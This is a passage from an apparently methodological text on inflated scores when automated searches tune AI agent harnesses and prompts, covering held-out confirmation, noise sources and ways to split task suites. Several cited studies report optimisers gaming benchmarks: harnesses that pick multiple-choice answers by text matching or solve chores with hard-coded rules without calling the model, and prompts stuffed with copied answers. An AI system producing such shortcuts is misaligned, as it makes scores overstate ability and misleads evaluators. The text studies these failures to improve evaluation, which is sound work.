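The band comes from a median, so two measurements of an identical harness should differ by more than the band about half the time. If the noise is normal, a 95% threshold for a difference would be about 2.9 times as wide, or roughly 9 points on OfficeQA. Ursekar and colleagues say that the band is descriptive and not a significance test. It also covers only reruns on fixed tasks, so it doesn't account for fit or difficulty.

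### Randomness in the run, the search and the split

A confirmation score depends on three sources of randomness. The first is run noise. The second is the search, because a different early result or a different suggestion from the proposer can change which configuration wins. The third is the split of tasks between those the search uses and those the evaluator holds out.

| Source of randomness | What to repeat | What stays fixed |
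|---|---|---|
| The run | Runs of the frozen winner | The winner and the tasks |
| The search | The whole search, from its starting configuration | The search procedure and both sets of tasks |
| The split | The division of the tasks, then the search and the confirmation | The search procedure and the pool of tasks |

Ursekar and colleagues ran each search twice, and some pairs had very different results. With the model Kimi K3 in one coding harness, the two searches on OfficeQA achieved normalised gains of 0.23 and 0.59. The resulting agents answered about 49% and about 73% of the held-out questions, a gap eight times the resolution band. In the model's native harness, the gains were 0.59 and 0.60. Two searches are too few to estimate the spread, as Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that it can be large.

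A claim about the search procedure requires repeated searches, because rerunning the 49% agent any number of times would not have shown that the same procedure could find a 73% agent.

The split matters because shared difficulty cancels within the search but not when the evaluator compares two sets of tasks. If an evaluator randomly divides 80 tasks into two halves, the difficulty variance in the example typically makes the halves differ by √(2 × 0.10/40), or 7.1 points. This alone could easily make an expected drop of 11 points show up as 4 or 18.

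Running a reference configuration on both halves helps separate difficulty from inflation. The search's starting configuration is suitable because nobody selected it for its score. Subtracting its change in score between the halves from the winner's change cancels the difference in difficulty but adds the reference's fit and run noise. In the example, the subtraction makes the estimate of the drop more precise only if the reference has at least two runs per task. Ursekar and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring every gain against the starting harness on the same held-out tasks. They use one fixed split for each benchmark, so their repeated searches don't show how much the results depend on the split.

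Some papers use "seed" to mean something other than the randomness in a run. Ursekar and colleagues use it for the starting harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) uses a seed to generate the records and faults that an agent encounters. A new seed in that benchmark produces a new version of a task, which can remove fit to the old version's details but not fit to the template that both versions share.

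### Reruns that are not fresh

The formulas assume that each new run is independent of the old ones. Several common practices break that assumption.

Evaluators sometimes try to eliminate run noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identically configured runs still differed, with standard deviations of at least 1 point. Small rounding differences in the hardware, which depend partly on what other requests the server is handling, can change one token and send the rest of the run on a different course. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens before one began to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source, and only the second fixed the bug.

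Temperature zero can also change what the evaluator is measuring. One of the models solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, in the same scaffold. Temperature is therefore part of the configuration, and the evaluator should freeze it at the value used in the search. Some hosted models don't accept a temperature setting, as Zhou and colleagues found with OpenAI's o4-mini.

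Fixing the random seed doesn't remove luck from the score, because if it works, the rerun just reproduces the original result. A perfectly repeatable score can still be high in large part because of one lucky sequence of random choices, and a small change to the prompt may lead to a different sequence.

Cached outputs have the same effect. To save money, some evaluation software stores a model's answers and reuses them for identical requests, so a supposed rerun only copies the earlier answers. Evaluators should turn caching off for the confirmation and compare a few transcripts with those from the search. Long transcripts that match word for word at a normal temperature suggest that answers are still being reused. Zhou and colleagues list provider-side caching and changes in how the provider serves the model as threats to their own results that they could not check. If the provider changes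 the model between search and confirmation, the winner's score may move for reasons unrelated to selection. Rerunning the starting configuration alongside the winner can expose such a change.

Failures in the test environment can affect many tasks at once. Ursekar and colleagues scored an off-the-shelf harness called goose on the 99 held-out OfficeQA tasks in three rounds and report a mean of 50.5% with a standard error of 12.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points between rounds. If the runs had been independent, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 5 points, even with every task at a 50% pass rate. Something must have affected a large share of the tasks in the same round, though the paper doesn't identify the cause. Adding tasks to a round doesn't average out such a fault, and in a search, a configuration can win because it ran while the servers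 were working. Evaluators can limit the damage by mixing the runs of different configurations and spreading them over several sessions.

The grader can also add noise, particularly when it is another AI model. Having the same model grade an answer repeatedly reduces this noise only a little, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. If ρ is the correlation between repeated ratings, N ratings are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ.

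Using several different graders helps more than calling the same grader repeatedly. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders judge 141 responses to a safety test. Differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average result, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Noise from repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. But graders aren't always the largest source of variation. In *AgentLens*, about 60% of the variation between runs came from whether the agent's work passed formal checks of task completion.

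A consistent grading error is worse than a noisy one, because neither fresh seeds nor fresh tasks remove it. If a grader gives higher scores to confident summaries, a configuration that writes them will score well on every task, and the formula will include that advantage in the configuration's true mean. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that their benchmark's original scorer gave 0.987 to both a correct set of trade records and an invented one, because it checked the format and the agent's own report but not the values. An effect they had predicted appeared under that scorer and disappeared when they checked the same runs against the correct records. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the winner's passes by hand, or with a method that the search didn't use, before doing more runs.

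## How far winning scores have fallen on held-out tasks

Several research groups have tested winning configurations on tasks not used in the search. Much of the gain measured during the search often disappeared, especially when the search used only a few dozen tasks. The groups disagree about whether the cause was luck, copied answers or broken scoring, which need different remedies.

### A research agent tuned on 24 questions

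Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tuned an agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. They used GEPA, a program in which a language model reads records of earlier attempts and rewrites the prompts. GEPA took those records from 24 training questions and chose between prompts by their average score on 24 validation questions. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0 if the agent's answer is wrong and otherwise depends on the quality of the citations. Lumer and colleagues then scored the starting prompts and the winning prompts on 500 test questions. The training, validation and test sets had no topics in common.

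On the validation questions, the starting prompts scored 0.672 and the best of six rewrites scored 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test questions, the scores were 0.702 and 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The improvement was real but less than half as large as on the validation questions. The gain shrank by 0.123 because the winning rewrite's score fell by 0.093 and the starting prompts' score rose by 0.030.

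They ran the whole search three times:

| Search | Gain on 24 validation questions | Gain on 500 test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

*Results from Lumer and colleagues; the last column uses unrounded gains.*

On average, half of the validation gain remained on the test. Validation may have ranked the three winners in the wrong order, since the first search's winner did better than the third's on validation but worse on the test.

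It is unsurprising that the differences vary this much with 24 questions. In the test results, the gain on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average gain on 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065, even without selection. If the six rewrites had been equally good, picking the one with the highest score would also have inflated the gain by about 0.06. Luck could therefore explain much of the average difference of 0.106, and Lumer and colleagues also blame selection on a small, noisy sample. They did not repeat the search with a larger validation set, which would have tested that explanation directly.

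### How the fall depends on the number of selection items

Hu and Tang did vary the size of the selection set. In their main experiment, whose design and hypotheses they fixed in writing beforehand, small language models rewrote their own instructions in loops of 20 rounds. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer required, sorting bank customers' messages by intent, and solving grade-school maths problems. Each loop used the same 16, 64 or 256 selection items in every round. They ran eight loops per set size for each of four combinations of model and task, and scored the results on 600 held-out items.

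The final scores mentioned earlier, which exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, came from the loops with 16 selection items. The excess was 5 to 12 points with 64 items and 1 to 5 with 256, depending on the model and task. If all candidates were equally good, quadrupling the number of items would halve the excess. The average excess did roughly halve between 16 and 64 items, from 16.7 to 7.7 points, but it fell by two thirds, to 2.6, between 64 and 256. Theory predicts a faster fall once the noise is small compared with the true differences between candidates, because less of the winner's lead is then due to luck.

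Established prompt optimisers had the same problem. Hu and Tang tested GEPA and MIPROv2, which writes a set of instructions in advance and searches among them. They also started some searches from an instruction that an earlier search had improved.

| Search method and task | Starting instruction | 16 items: reported gain | 16 items: held-out gain | 256 items: reported gain | 256 items: held-out gain |
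|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, questions | One sentence | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, bank messages | One sentence | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, questions | One sentence | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, bank messages | One sentence | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| GEPA, questions | Already improved | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank messages | Already improved | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
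| Keep-if-better loop, questions | Already improved | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Keep-if-better loop, bank messages | Already improved | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

*Average gains over the starting instruction, in percentage points, from Hu and Tang. "Reported" means measured on the selection items.*

A search can find a real improvement even when its winning score is inflated. Of the 45 points GEPA gained on the question task, 18.5 were real, about as many as it gained with 256 items. But when the starting instruction was already good, there was little room to improve, and nearly all of the gain measured on 16 items was inflation. An evaluator who starts with a competent scaffold should expect a similar result.

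The GEPA rows differ in the number of candidates as well as the number of items. At the same budget, GEPA could collect about ten times as many candidates with 16 items as with 256, which made it more likely that one would score high by luck. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, so its rows come closer to isolating the effect of set size. On the question task, the larger set removed nearly all of the overstatement and led MIPROv2 to pick better instructions, which raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

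Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current winner on 64 items the search had not used. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a 16-item search. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was about as large as the average true gain in those loops, 6.2 points.

Hu and Tang tested only instructions, used models of up to 27 billion parameters, and included no agents or coding tasks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in another study of prompt tuning, which used multiple-choice questions in maths and law. The winners' scores averaged 1 to 3 points above a reference value that weights all the shortlisted configurations almost equally, so some of the excess may be because the winners really were better than the rest.

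### Searches that rewrite the harness

Capability searches usually change more than an instruction. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. The search methods were Meta-Harness, the coding-agent search described earlier; SkillOpt, which edits a written guide for the agent; and AHE, which edits prompts, tools and memory. The benchmarks were research-level maths questions (LiveMath), a test of creative association (CREATE), software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and a text simulation of household chores (ALFWorld). The searches used 35 to 120 tasks, and the test sets had 50 to 561.

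In 21 of the 25 combinations, the new harness was significantly better than the starting one on the search tasks. ALFWorld is a special case, discussed below. In the other 15 combinations, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain 13 times and less than half as large 8 times. In 4 cases, the new harness did worse than the starting one on the test set.

Two of those failures look like bad luck in selection. On the software bugs, one model solved about four more of the 48 search tasks with its new harness, and another solved about six more. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark-specific tricks in the code and no extra computing that explained the gains, yet both harnesses did worse than the starting ones on the test set. With only 50 test tasks, they may not be worse, but there's no sign that they are better. Both had passed a significance test on the search tasks, but that kind of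 test, like ordinary error bars, doesn't correct for selection.

Choosing the winner on separate validation tasks improved test scores somewhat. In 16 combinations that used Meta-Harness, Ding and colleagues tested both the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score. Choosing by validation score instead of search score raised the average test score by 8.5 percentage points on software bugs, 8.0 on household chores and only 0.8 on maths, and lowered it slightly on the creative task. The test score was higher in 10 of the 16 combinations and lower in 6.

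The mixed result isn't surprising, since the validation sets had only 18 to 80 tasks, and a harness can also score well by luck on so few. The proposer also saw each harness's overall validation score, so the validation tasks were already part of the search by the time of the final choice. Ding and colleagues stress that in 14 of the 16 combinations, the validation-chosen harness still gained less on the test than the search-chosen harness had gained during the search. That comparison is too strict, because luck inflated the search gain, and no selection method could have carried that part of the gain over to the test.

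### Luck, adaptation and memorised answers

Hu and Tang's winning scores fell almost entirely because the winning instructions were fitted to the specific items used to select them, not because of noise between runs. Their models always chose the most likely next token, and their software scored each instruction on each item once and reused the result. Across separate runs, at most 1.5% of the starting instruction's answers on the two sorting tasks changed between right and wrong, although nearly 10% changed on the maths problems. Running a winner again on its 16 sorting items would have given nearly the same inflated score.

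Most of this fit seems to have arisen by chance, not from the proposer targeting particular items. In the main experiment, the proposer saw failures from a separate pool and never the selection items. In earlier, exploratory runs it did see failures from the selection set, but the inflation late in the search was not clearly larger. With 16 items it was 16.5 points, against 13.6 in the main experiment, with standard errors of about 2 points. With 64 items the two were practically equal. The two sets of runs covered somewhat different settings, which could hide a moderate effect of seeing those failures. A small model writing an instruction of about 120 words also has little room to target particular items, far less than a strong model writing hundreds of lines of code.

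In Lumer and colleagues' study, GEPA copied answers to training questions into the winning prompts. This material made up 52% of the words in the planning prompt and 39% in the research prompt. It could hardly have raised the validation score, because the validation questions were about other topics.

Lumer and colleagues also tested whether the answers copied into the winning prompt helped on the questions they came from. On the 24 training questions, the winner beat the starting prompts by 0.090, about the same as its 0.079 gain on unseen topics and far below its 0.202 gain in validation. On new questions about the training topics, it gained less where the prompt contained answers from that topic (0.071) than where it didn't (0.154). They ran each question only once, so the figures are uncertain, but the copied answers didn't produce the large validation gain. Copied answers could do more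 harm in a search whose selection tasks overlap with the training tasks.

Lumer and colleagues attribute part of the noise to the AI models that graded the citations, but a side experiment gives this little support. The difference between validation and held-out gains was 0.049 when three gradings of each answer were averaged and 0.043 with a single grading. With two searches per condition, this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that one model tends to repeat its own misjudgments. The choice of questions and the variation between the agent's runs are more likely sources of the noise.

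### When the scoring itself is unreliable

A search can also go wrong because its scores are not comparable between candidates. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied this in an agent that competes in machine-learning contests on Kaggle. The search produces a program that solves one contest, so the held-out data are rows from that contest rather than separate tasks.

They split each contest's labelled data once. The agent trained its models on 80%, the search scored candidates on another 10%, and the last 10% was only for choosing the final submission. The agent never saw the labels in the two smaller parts, and separate software did the scoring. For comparison, they let agents report their own scores from validation data that the agents split themselves. The final results, on the contests' test data, show where each submission would have ranked among the human entries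 (higher is better):

| Scoring during the search | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and fixed | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

*Average percentile rank over 30 contests, from Hambardzumyan and colleagues.*

With self-reported scores, performance stopped improving after the first day. Toledo and colleagues (2025) had seen a similar decline in long searches with their earlier agent and attributed it to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues disagree because, with hidden, fixed scoring, test results kept improving even when they chose the final submission using the same data that had guided the search. Choosing it using the unseen 10% made little difference. They blame inconsistent scoring, including lucky data splits and bugs. One faulty evaluation program gave perfect validation scores on every split, which ruined the rest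 of that search.

They make a good case that memorising the validation data was not the main problem. However, they simultaneously changed who did the scoring, whether the split was fixed, and whether the agent could see the labels, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Hidden scoring was already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, so most of its advantage appeared too early to be explained by the effects of a long search.

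A tenth of a contest's data can contain thousands of examples, so luck affects scores on it much less than scores on a few dozen agent tasks. The results therefore don't mean that an evaluator with 40 tasks can safely choose a configuration and report its score on the same tasks.

### Gains that survive for the wrong reason

If the search tasks and the held-out tasks share a flaw, a misleading gain can pass the held-out test. Ding and colleagues identified an example in LiveMath, where some multiple-choice questions include an option stating that another answer is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was right every time. All three search methods found the pattern. In one Meta-Harness result, the code picked the option by matching its text, without calling the model.

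The trick worked just as well on the test questions because the whole benchmark had the same pattern. This harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that included the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% was therefore a poor measure of mathematical ability, even though it came from held-out questions.

The ALFWorld result was more extreme. For the smallest model, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program with fixed rules about where objects usually are and how to heat, cool or clean them. The program solved every search task and 93% of the test tasks, including types of chore that were not in the search. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, may have had prior knowledge of the benchmark. The program never calls the small model, so its score doesn't measure what that model can do.

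To detect such cases, Ding and colleagues divide the search gain into three parts:

- The shortcut part is the score that the new harness loses when they disable its benchmark-specific tricks.
- The computing part is the improvement that the starting harness achieves with as much computing as the new one uses.
- The remainder is an upper limit on the general improvement, because some tricks may have escaped detection.

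Across the 21 combinations with significant gains, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the search gain on average and extra computing for 14%. The shortcut part, which Ding and colleagues call "overfitting", doesn't predict how far a score will fall on held-out tasks. On LiveMath and ALFWorld, the shortcuts also worked on the held-out tasks, and the two software harnesses that did worse on held-out tasks had no detected shortcuts. Evaluators need the held-out score to detect luck, and they need to inspect the winning harness to detect shortcuts that work on both the search and held-out tasks.

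Faults in the evaluation software can also survive a retest on fresh data. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, began with a search around a small model trained on the biology of ageing. The search had found a gain that held up on fresh data, but an audit then found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer to every question as part of the conversation. The retest could not have exposed this fault, because the fresh data had passed through the same software. When Xu and Chen introduced six known faults, one at a time, retesting through the same pipeline reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess.

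They also found a large held-out gain that meant little for a different reason. Two GEPA searches raised a 14-billion-parameter model's test-set accuracy on questions about ageing by 34 points, but the starting setup had scored only 20%. The two winners scored 54% and 55%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 54%. On questions about mortality, the winners answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time. The gain over the starting setup was real, but there was no clear sign that the model was distinguishing between the questions any better than a fixed answer would. An evaluator can catch this by scoring a trivial strategy on the same held-out tasks.

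### Gaps that measure selection loss

Some published gaps that look like winner's drops are estimates of selection loss, the performance lost by picking the wrong candidate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that after 24 hours, their agent's final submissions ranked about 4 percentile points below those of an oracle that sees the hidden test scores and picks the best submission. They also cite Toledo and colleagues' finding that choosing by test score raised the share of attempts winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Neither figure compares a winner's search score with its later score.

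In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared several ways of running a coding agent on Kaggle contests for 24 hours. When the agent made repeated independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, its result was 6.8 percentile points below the oracle's. When it worked in one continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that a single session tends to reuse one validation procedure, which makes its scores easier to compare.

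More attempts can improve the best available result more than the submitted one. On 14 of the contests, running three sessions in parallel raised the oracle's score from 69.3 to 71.8, but raised the score of the agent's own choice only from 66.5 to 67.8. When the sessions could also send each other messages, the oracle scored 68.6 and the agent's choice 58.9. The confidence intervals are wide, but the last case shows how an agent can produce good work and then fail to submit it.

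These oracle gaps probably overstate the selection loss. The oracle picks the highest of several noisy test scores, so the winner's curse inflates its score too. Even if every submission were equally good, the oracle would appear to beat any other way of choosing.

### Where the studies agree

On average, gains were larger during the search than on held-out tasks, and the gap was greatest when selection sets were small. Useful improvements often carried over to held-out tasks, particularly when the starting configuration was poor. Studies disagree about what caused the gap partly because their settings differed. Chance was the main cause for Hu and Tang's short instructions, benchmark-specific tricks were common where a strong model could write the harness, and inconsistent scoring was the main cause in the Kaggle contests.

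None of these studies tests a dangerous capability. Their tasks range from sorting bank messages to fixing software bugs. Small suites will inflate a winner's score on any subject, but the size of the effect may differ for dangerous capabilities. Hacking tasks, for example, can take an agent many steps, and their results may vary more from run to run than Hu and Tang's nearly repeatable answers did. Hu and Tang expect a larger winner's curse where such variation adds noise to each candidate's score.

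Lumer and colleagues ran three searches with the same agent and the same tasks, and the validation gains shrank by 61%, 55% and 23% on held-out tasks. This spread is another reason to run a confirmation instead of subtracting an average drop from the validation score.

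## Dividing a task suite between search and confirmation

An evaluator who wants to confirm a winning configuration on held-out tasks has to divide the suite before the search begins. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the same data that produces the reported result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". The network tells evaluators to document the split and not to look at the held-out part while tuning. It says little about which tasks to hold out, and a poor division can leave much of the inflation from the search in the confirmation score.

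### What makes a task fresh

A task is fresh if nothing and nobody involved in the search has learned from it. The search program must not use its score, and a model that proposes changes must not read its text, its transcripts or its grader's output. The people steering the search must not see any of these either, because an engineer who once debugged a task with an odd file format may later write a hint about that format without thinking of the task.

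METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, suggests using its public tasks for development and its non-public tasks for the final test. This split also makes it less likely that the test tasks were in the model's training data. In a separate experiment on agents, METR had to drop some tasks because it had not held them out during development.

Choosing which tasks to include can leak information too. For some kinds of task in that experiment, METR first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the tasks only if the agent had some success. METR warns that this may exaggerate the differences between agents of similar ability. Dropping held-out tasks because the winning configuration fails them would be much worse.

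Overall scores reveal less than transcripts do, but they still reveal something. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, had a language model rewrite a coding agent's harness over six rounds. The model could not read the 50 validation tasks or the agent's attempts at them. After each round, however, it learned the overall validation score and which of those tasks had changed between pass and fail. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much, on average, the chosen harness's validation score can exceed its true success rate:

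√((ln F + ln(T + 1)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of validation tasks, T is the number of rounds, and F is the number of different feedback sequences the search could have received. With 50 tasks and six rounds, the limit on inflation is 14 points if the validation score is used only to pick the final harness. It is 25 points if each round returns a single "better" or "worse", and 51 points if each round returns the overall score. If each round returns a list of the tasks whose results changed, the limit exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The real inflation is probably far smaller, but tasks that have supplied feedback are no longer held out, so Wang and colleagues used other tasks for the final test.

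### Ways to split a suite

| Split | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Evaluators picking convenient tasks | The parts may differ in difficulty, and near-copies can land on both sides |
| Stratified by difficulty | Chance differences in difficulty | Every task needs a difficulty estimate, and near-copies can still land on both sides |
| By family | Near-copies, and tricks that work on one source | Fewer independent groups, and a whole skill may land on one side |
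| By date | Older tasks that the model or the developers already know | Newer tasks may be harder or of a different kind |

A random split is the easiest to defend because nobody decides which tasks to hold out, but the halves can differ in difficulty by chance. In the earlier illustrative example, two random halves of an 80-task suite typically differed by 7.1 points.

In a stratified split, the evaluator sorts the tasks into groups of similar difficulty and draws the same share from each group. If the groups account for four fifths of the variation in difficulty, the typical gap falls from 7.1 to 3.2 points. The evaluator can estimate difficulty by running a simple agent on every task, but this costs money and produces transcripts of the held-out tasks that nobody involved in the search may read. The evaluator can instead use the time humans take to do each task, which requires no agent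 runs. METR sorts its tasks into seven levels this way, from 1–4 minutes to 64–256 hours, though it concedes that human time isn't a great measure of how hard a task is for a model.

Neither method deals with tasks that are near-copies of each other. METR's experiment had 195 tasks in 12 families, and one family consisted of two parts of a larger job in which the agent had to use a commercial service to imitate a person's voice. A search that includes one part will probably record how the service works, and that information would help with the other part. A random split into halves would separate the two parts about half the time, and would almost certainly put some of the suite's six tasks about building a small web service in each half. METR avoided the problem by keeping all 195 tasks out of development.

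For example, suppose 80 tasks form 40 pairs of near-copies, and an evaluator splits the tasks at random into halves. About 20 of the 40 held-out tasks will have a near-copy in the search half. If the search raises the pass rate on its own tasks by 20 points purely by noting facts about them, and these notes help equally with the near-copies, the held-out score rises by about 10 points. The gain on new tasks would be zero, which the evaluator would have seen by keeping both tasks of each pair in the same half.

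Near-duplicate tasks split between the search and held-out halves are a particular problem for configurations with a memory. The harness in *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps records of its search tasks and, for each new task, retrieves the most similar past successes and failures. If a held-out task has a near-duplicate in the search half, the harness is likely to retrieve that task's record.

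The appropriate breadth of a family depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Keeping near-copies together is enough to support a claim about further tasks of the same kinds. If the claim extends to kinds of task absent from the search, everything from one source has to stay on one side. A split by source could have exposed the multiple-choice shortcut that Ding and colleagues found throughout LiveMath. Lumer and colleagues chose an intermediate level, keeping the topics of their question sets apart.

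Broad families make a suite hard to divide. In METR's suite, only one family, with two tasks, was about cybersecurity, so a split by family would have left either the search or the confirmation with no cybersecurity tasks. Three question-answering families held 137 of the 195 tasks. Tasks within a family also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information about new families than the same number of independent tasks would. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the formula given earlier for repeated grades implies that five tasks from one family provide as much information as about 2.3 independent ones. Forty held-out tasks in eight such families would then be equivalent to about 18 independent tasks.

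A split by date, with the newest tasks held out, suits benchmarks that keep adding tasks. It rules out memorised answers only if the held-out tasks are also newer than the model's training data. Near-copies can still appear on both sides of the split, because a software project or a competition can produce similar tasks year after year.

### Two parts or three

Two sets of tasks, one for search and one for confirmation, are enough for an unbiased confirmation score, as long as the confirmation tasks aren't used to propose changes or choose among finalists. A third set, used only to choose among finalists, can help the evaluator pick a better winner, but it doesn't make the confirmation score less biased.

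The third set is most useful when the proposer reads transcripts or answers. Some finalists may then do well on the search tasks mainly because they contain facts about those tasks. METR's protocol suggests that teams write extra "train" tasks so that they can improve their agents without overfitting to the development tasks. Huang and colleagues report results for the harness they selected by validation, not the one with the highest score during training.

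In 15 of 18 searches by Wang and colleagues, the harness with the best validation score did at least as well on the main test as the harness from the last round. It was up to 6.8 points better and never more than 1.6 points worse. In two searches, the starting harness had the best validation score, so nothing the search produced was selected. These results support choosing a harness by validation score over taking the last one, but they don't show that choosing by validation score is better than choosing by search score. Ding and colleagues' results on that comparison were mixed.

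Two sets are enough when the evaluator compares a handful of configurations written in advance, or when a fixed rule such as "use the last version" determines the winner. The evaluator may also have to settle for two when the suite is too small to divide again. Running the finalists again on the tasks already used can improve the choice without using more tasks. Wang and colleagues did this with the two harnesses that scored best on validation. The reruns were justified because about half of the changes between pass and fail in their validation runs did not recur when they repeated the run. Such reruns reduce only the error in the choice that comes from random variation between runs.

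The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends three sets, but with different purposes. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the suite and report results on the remaining 20–30%. They therefore propose and choose configurations on the same set. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks is typically what matters. A 40-task suite would leave 8 to 12 tasks for confirmation, so a 50% pass rate would have a standard error of 14 to 18 percentage points.

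### Running the starting configuration on the held-out tasks

The starting configuration should also run on the held-out tasks, as a reference for separating task difficulty from inflated scores. AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments includes an appropriate baseline.

The winner and the starting configuration face the same tasks, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared difficulty. With μ again as the true mean, this leaves

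gain = μ(winner) − μ(start) + differences in fit and run noise.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much this subtraction can change the interpretation. They tested every harness on Python tasks released in March 2026 and on tasks released in July 2026 in five programming languages.

| Harness | March tasks | Gain over start | July tasks | Gain over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 34.0% | – | 27.4% | – |
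| Found by Meta-Harness | 39.2% | 5.2 | 28.7% | 1.2 |
| Found by Meta-Harness with VERSE added | 42.3% | 8.3 | 37.7% | 10.3 |

*Results from Wang and colleagues, averaged over three runs per task; gains in percentage points.*

The harness found by Meta-Harness scored 10.5 points lower on the confirmation set than on the search set. The untuned starting harness showed more than half of that drop, so that part of the drop reflects harder tasks. The VERSE harness scored 4.6 points lower on the confirmation set, but its gain over the starting harness grew.

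Pairing the two configurations on the same tasks also makes the estimated gain more precise. With 40 held-out tasks, three runs per task and the variances from the illustrative example, the standard error of the gain is 5.9 points. It would be 9.2 points if the evaluator compared the winner's score with the starting configuration's score on 40 other tasks.

The starting configuration needs about as many runs as the winner, because noise in either score affects the measured gain equally. Wang and colleagues measured their unchanged starting harness three times on the March tasks and got 34.0%, 32.7% and 31.8%, even though each figure averaged three runs per task. Because these scores span 2.2 points, a gain of 2 points would be weak evidence of improvement.

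In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) treats a development score far above the test score as a warning sign. If evaluators suspect overfitting, METR advises them to also test a less heavily tuned agent. Without a second agent, they can't tell whether the selected agent overfitted or the test tasks are harder. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the advice.

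A developer that has set a danger threshold at 50% needs the winner's own success rate as well as the paired gain, to know whether the winner passes half of such tasks. Chance differences in task difficulty still affect that success rate estimate. Pairing also helps little if the starting configuration fails every held-out task, because it then scores zero whether the tasks are slightly or far too hard for it.

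### A split by difficulty: Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues divided their hacking puzzles carefully but then used the test puzzles to choose which results to highlight. They began with 100 puzzles and removed ten unusable ones: seven relied on outside servers (several of which had shut down), two needed the agent to look at images, and one lacked essential files. Removing these puzzles doesn't favour any configuration, because the defects are in the puzzles themselves.

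To estimate difficulty, they ran their basic agent ten times on each of the 90 remaining puzzles. They sorted the puzzles into five equal groups by success rate and assigned the same share of each group to the test set. This gave 54 development puzzles and 36 test puzzles, with about seven test puzzles from each group. The two sets were therefore well matched in difficulty for the basic agent, which later served as the baseline. But they stratified only by difficulty, so puzzles that share a trick could end up on opposite sides of the split.

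Wei and colleagues tested five kinds of change to the agent at various settings and plotted the scores on the 36 test puzzles against computing cost. For the headline comparison, they picked the best point within a fixed budget for each kind of change, which reintroduced selection, this time on the test scores. Another plot shows the best score among a series of candidates that the search proposed. The search used development scores, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the plotted test scores belong to the candidate that did best in development or the one that did best on the test.

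The inflation is probably modest. Some points on the curves differ only in the number of tries, and more tries can only raise the true chance of at least one success, so picking the largest feasible number involves little luck. For other settings, the illustrative variances suggest that picking the best of five equally good settings, each run 12 times on 36 puzzles, would add roughly 4 points, compared with the headline gain of about 23. Wei and colleagues could have avoided this doubt by choosing every setting on the 54 development puzzles and reporting its score on the other 36.

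They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the runs of each puzzle while keeping the 36 puzzles fixed. The intervals therefore apply to the suite rate and are too narrow for a claim about hacking puzzles in general.

### A split by date: VERSE

Wang and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of real software problems. They drew 110 search tasks and 50 validation tasks from a pool released between January 2025 and February 2026. They took the 108 test tasks from the March 2026 release and fixed this set before developing their method. This split makes the test resemble the agent's future work but, unlike Wei and colleagues' split, does not balance difficulty. The test tasks may therefore be harder or easier than the search tasks, which can be detected only by comparison with the paired baseline.

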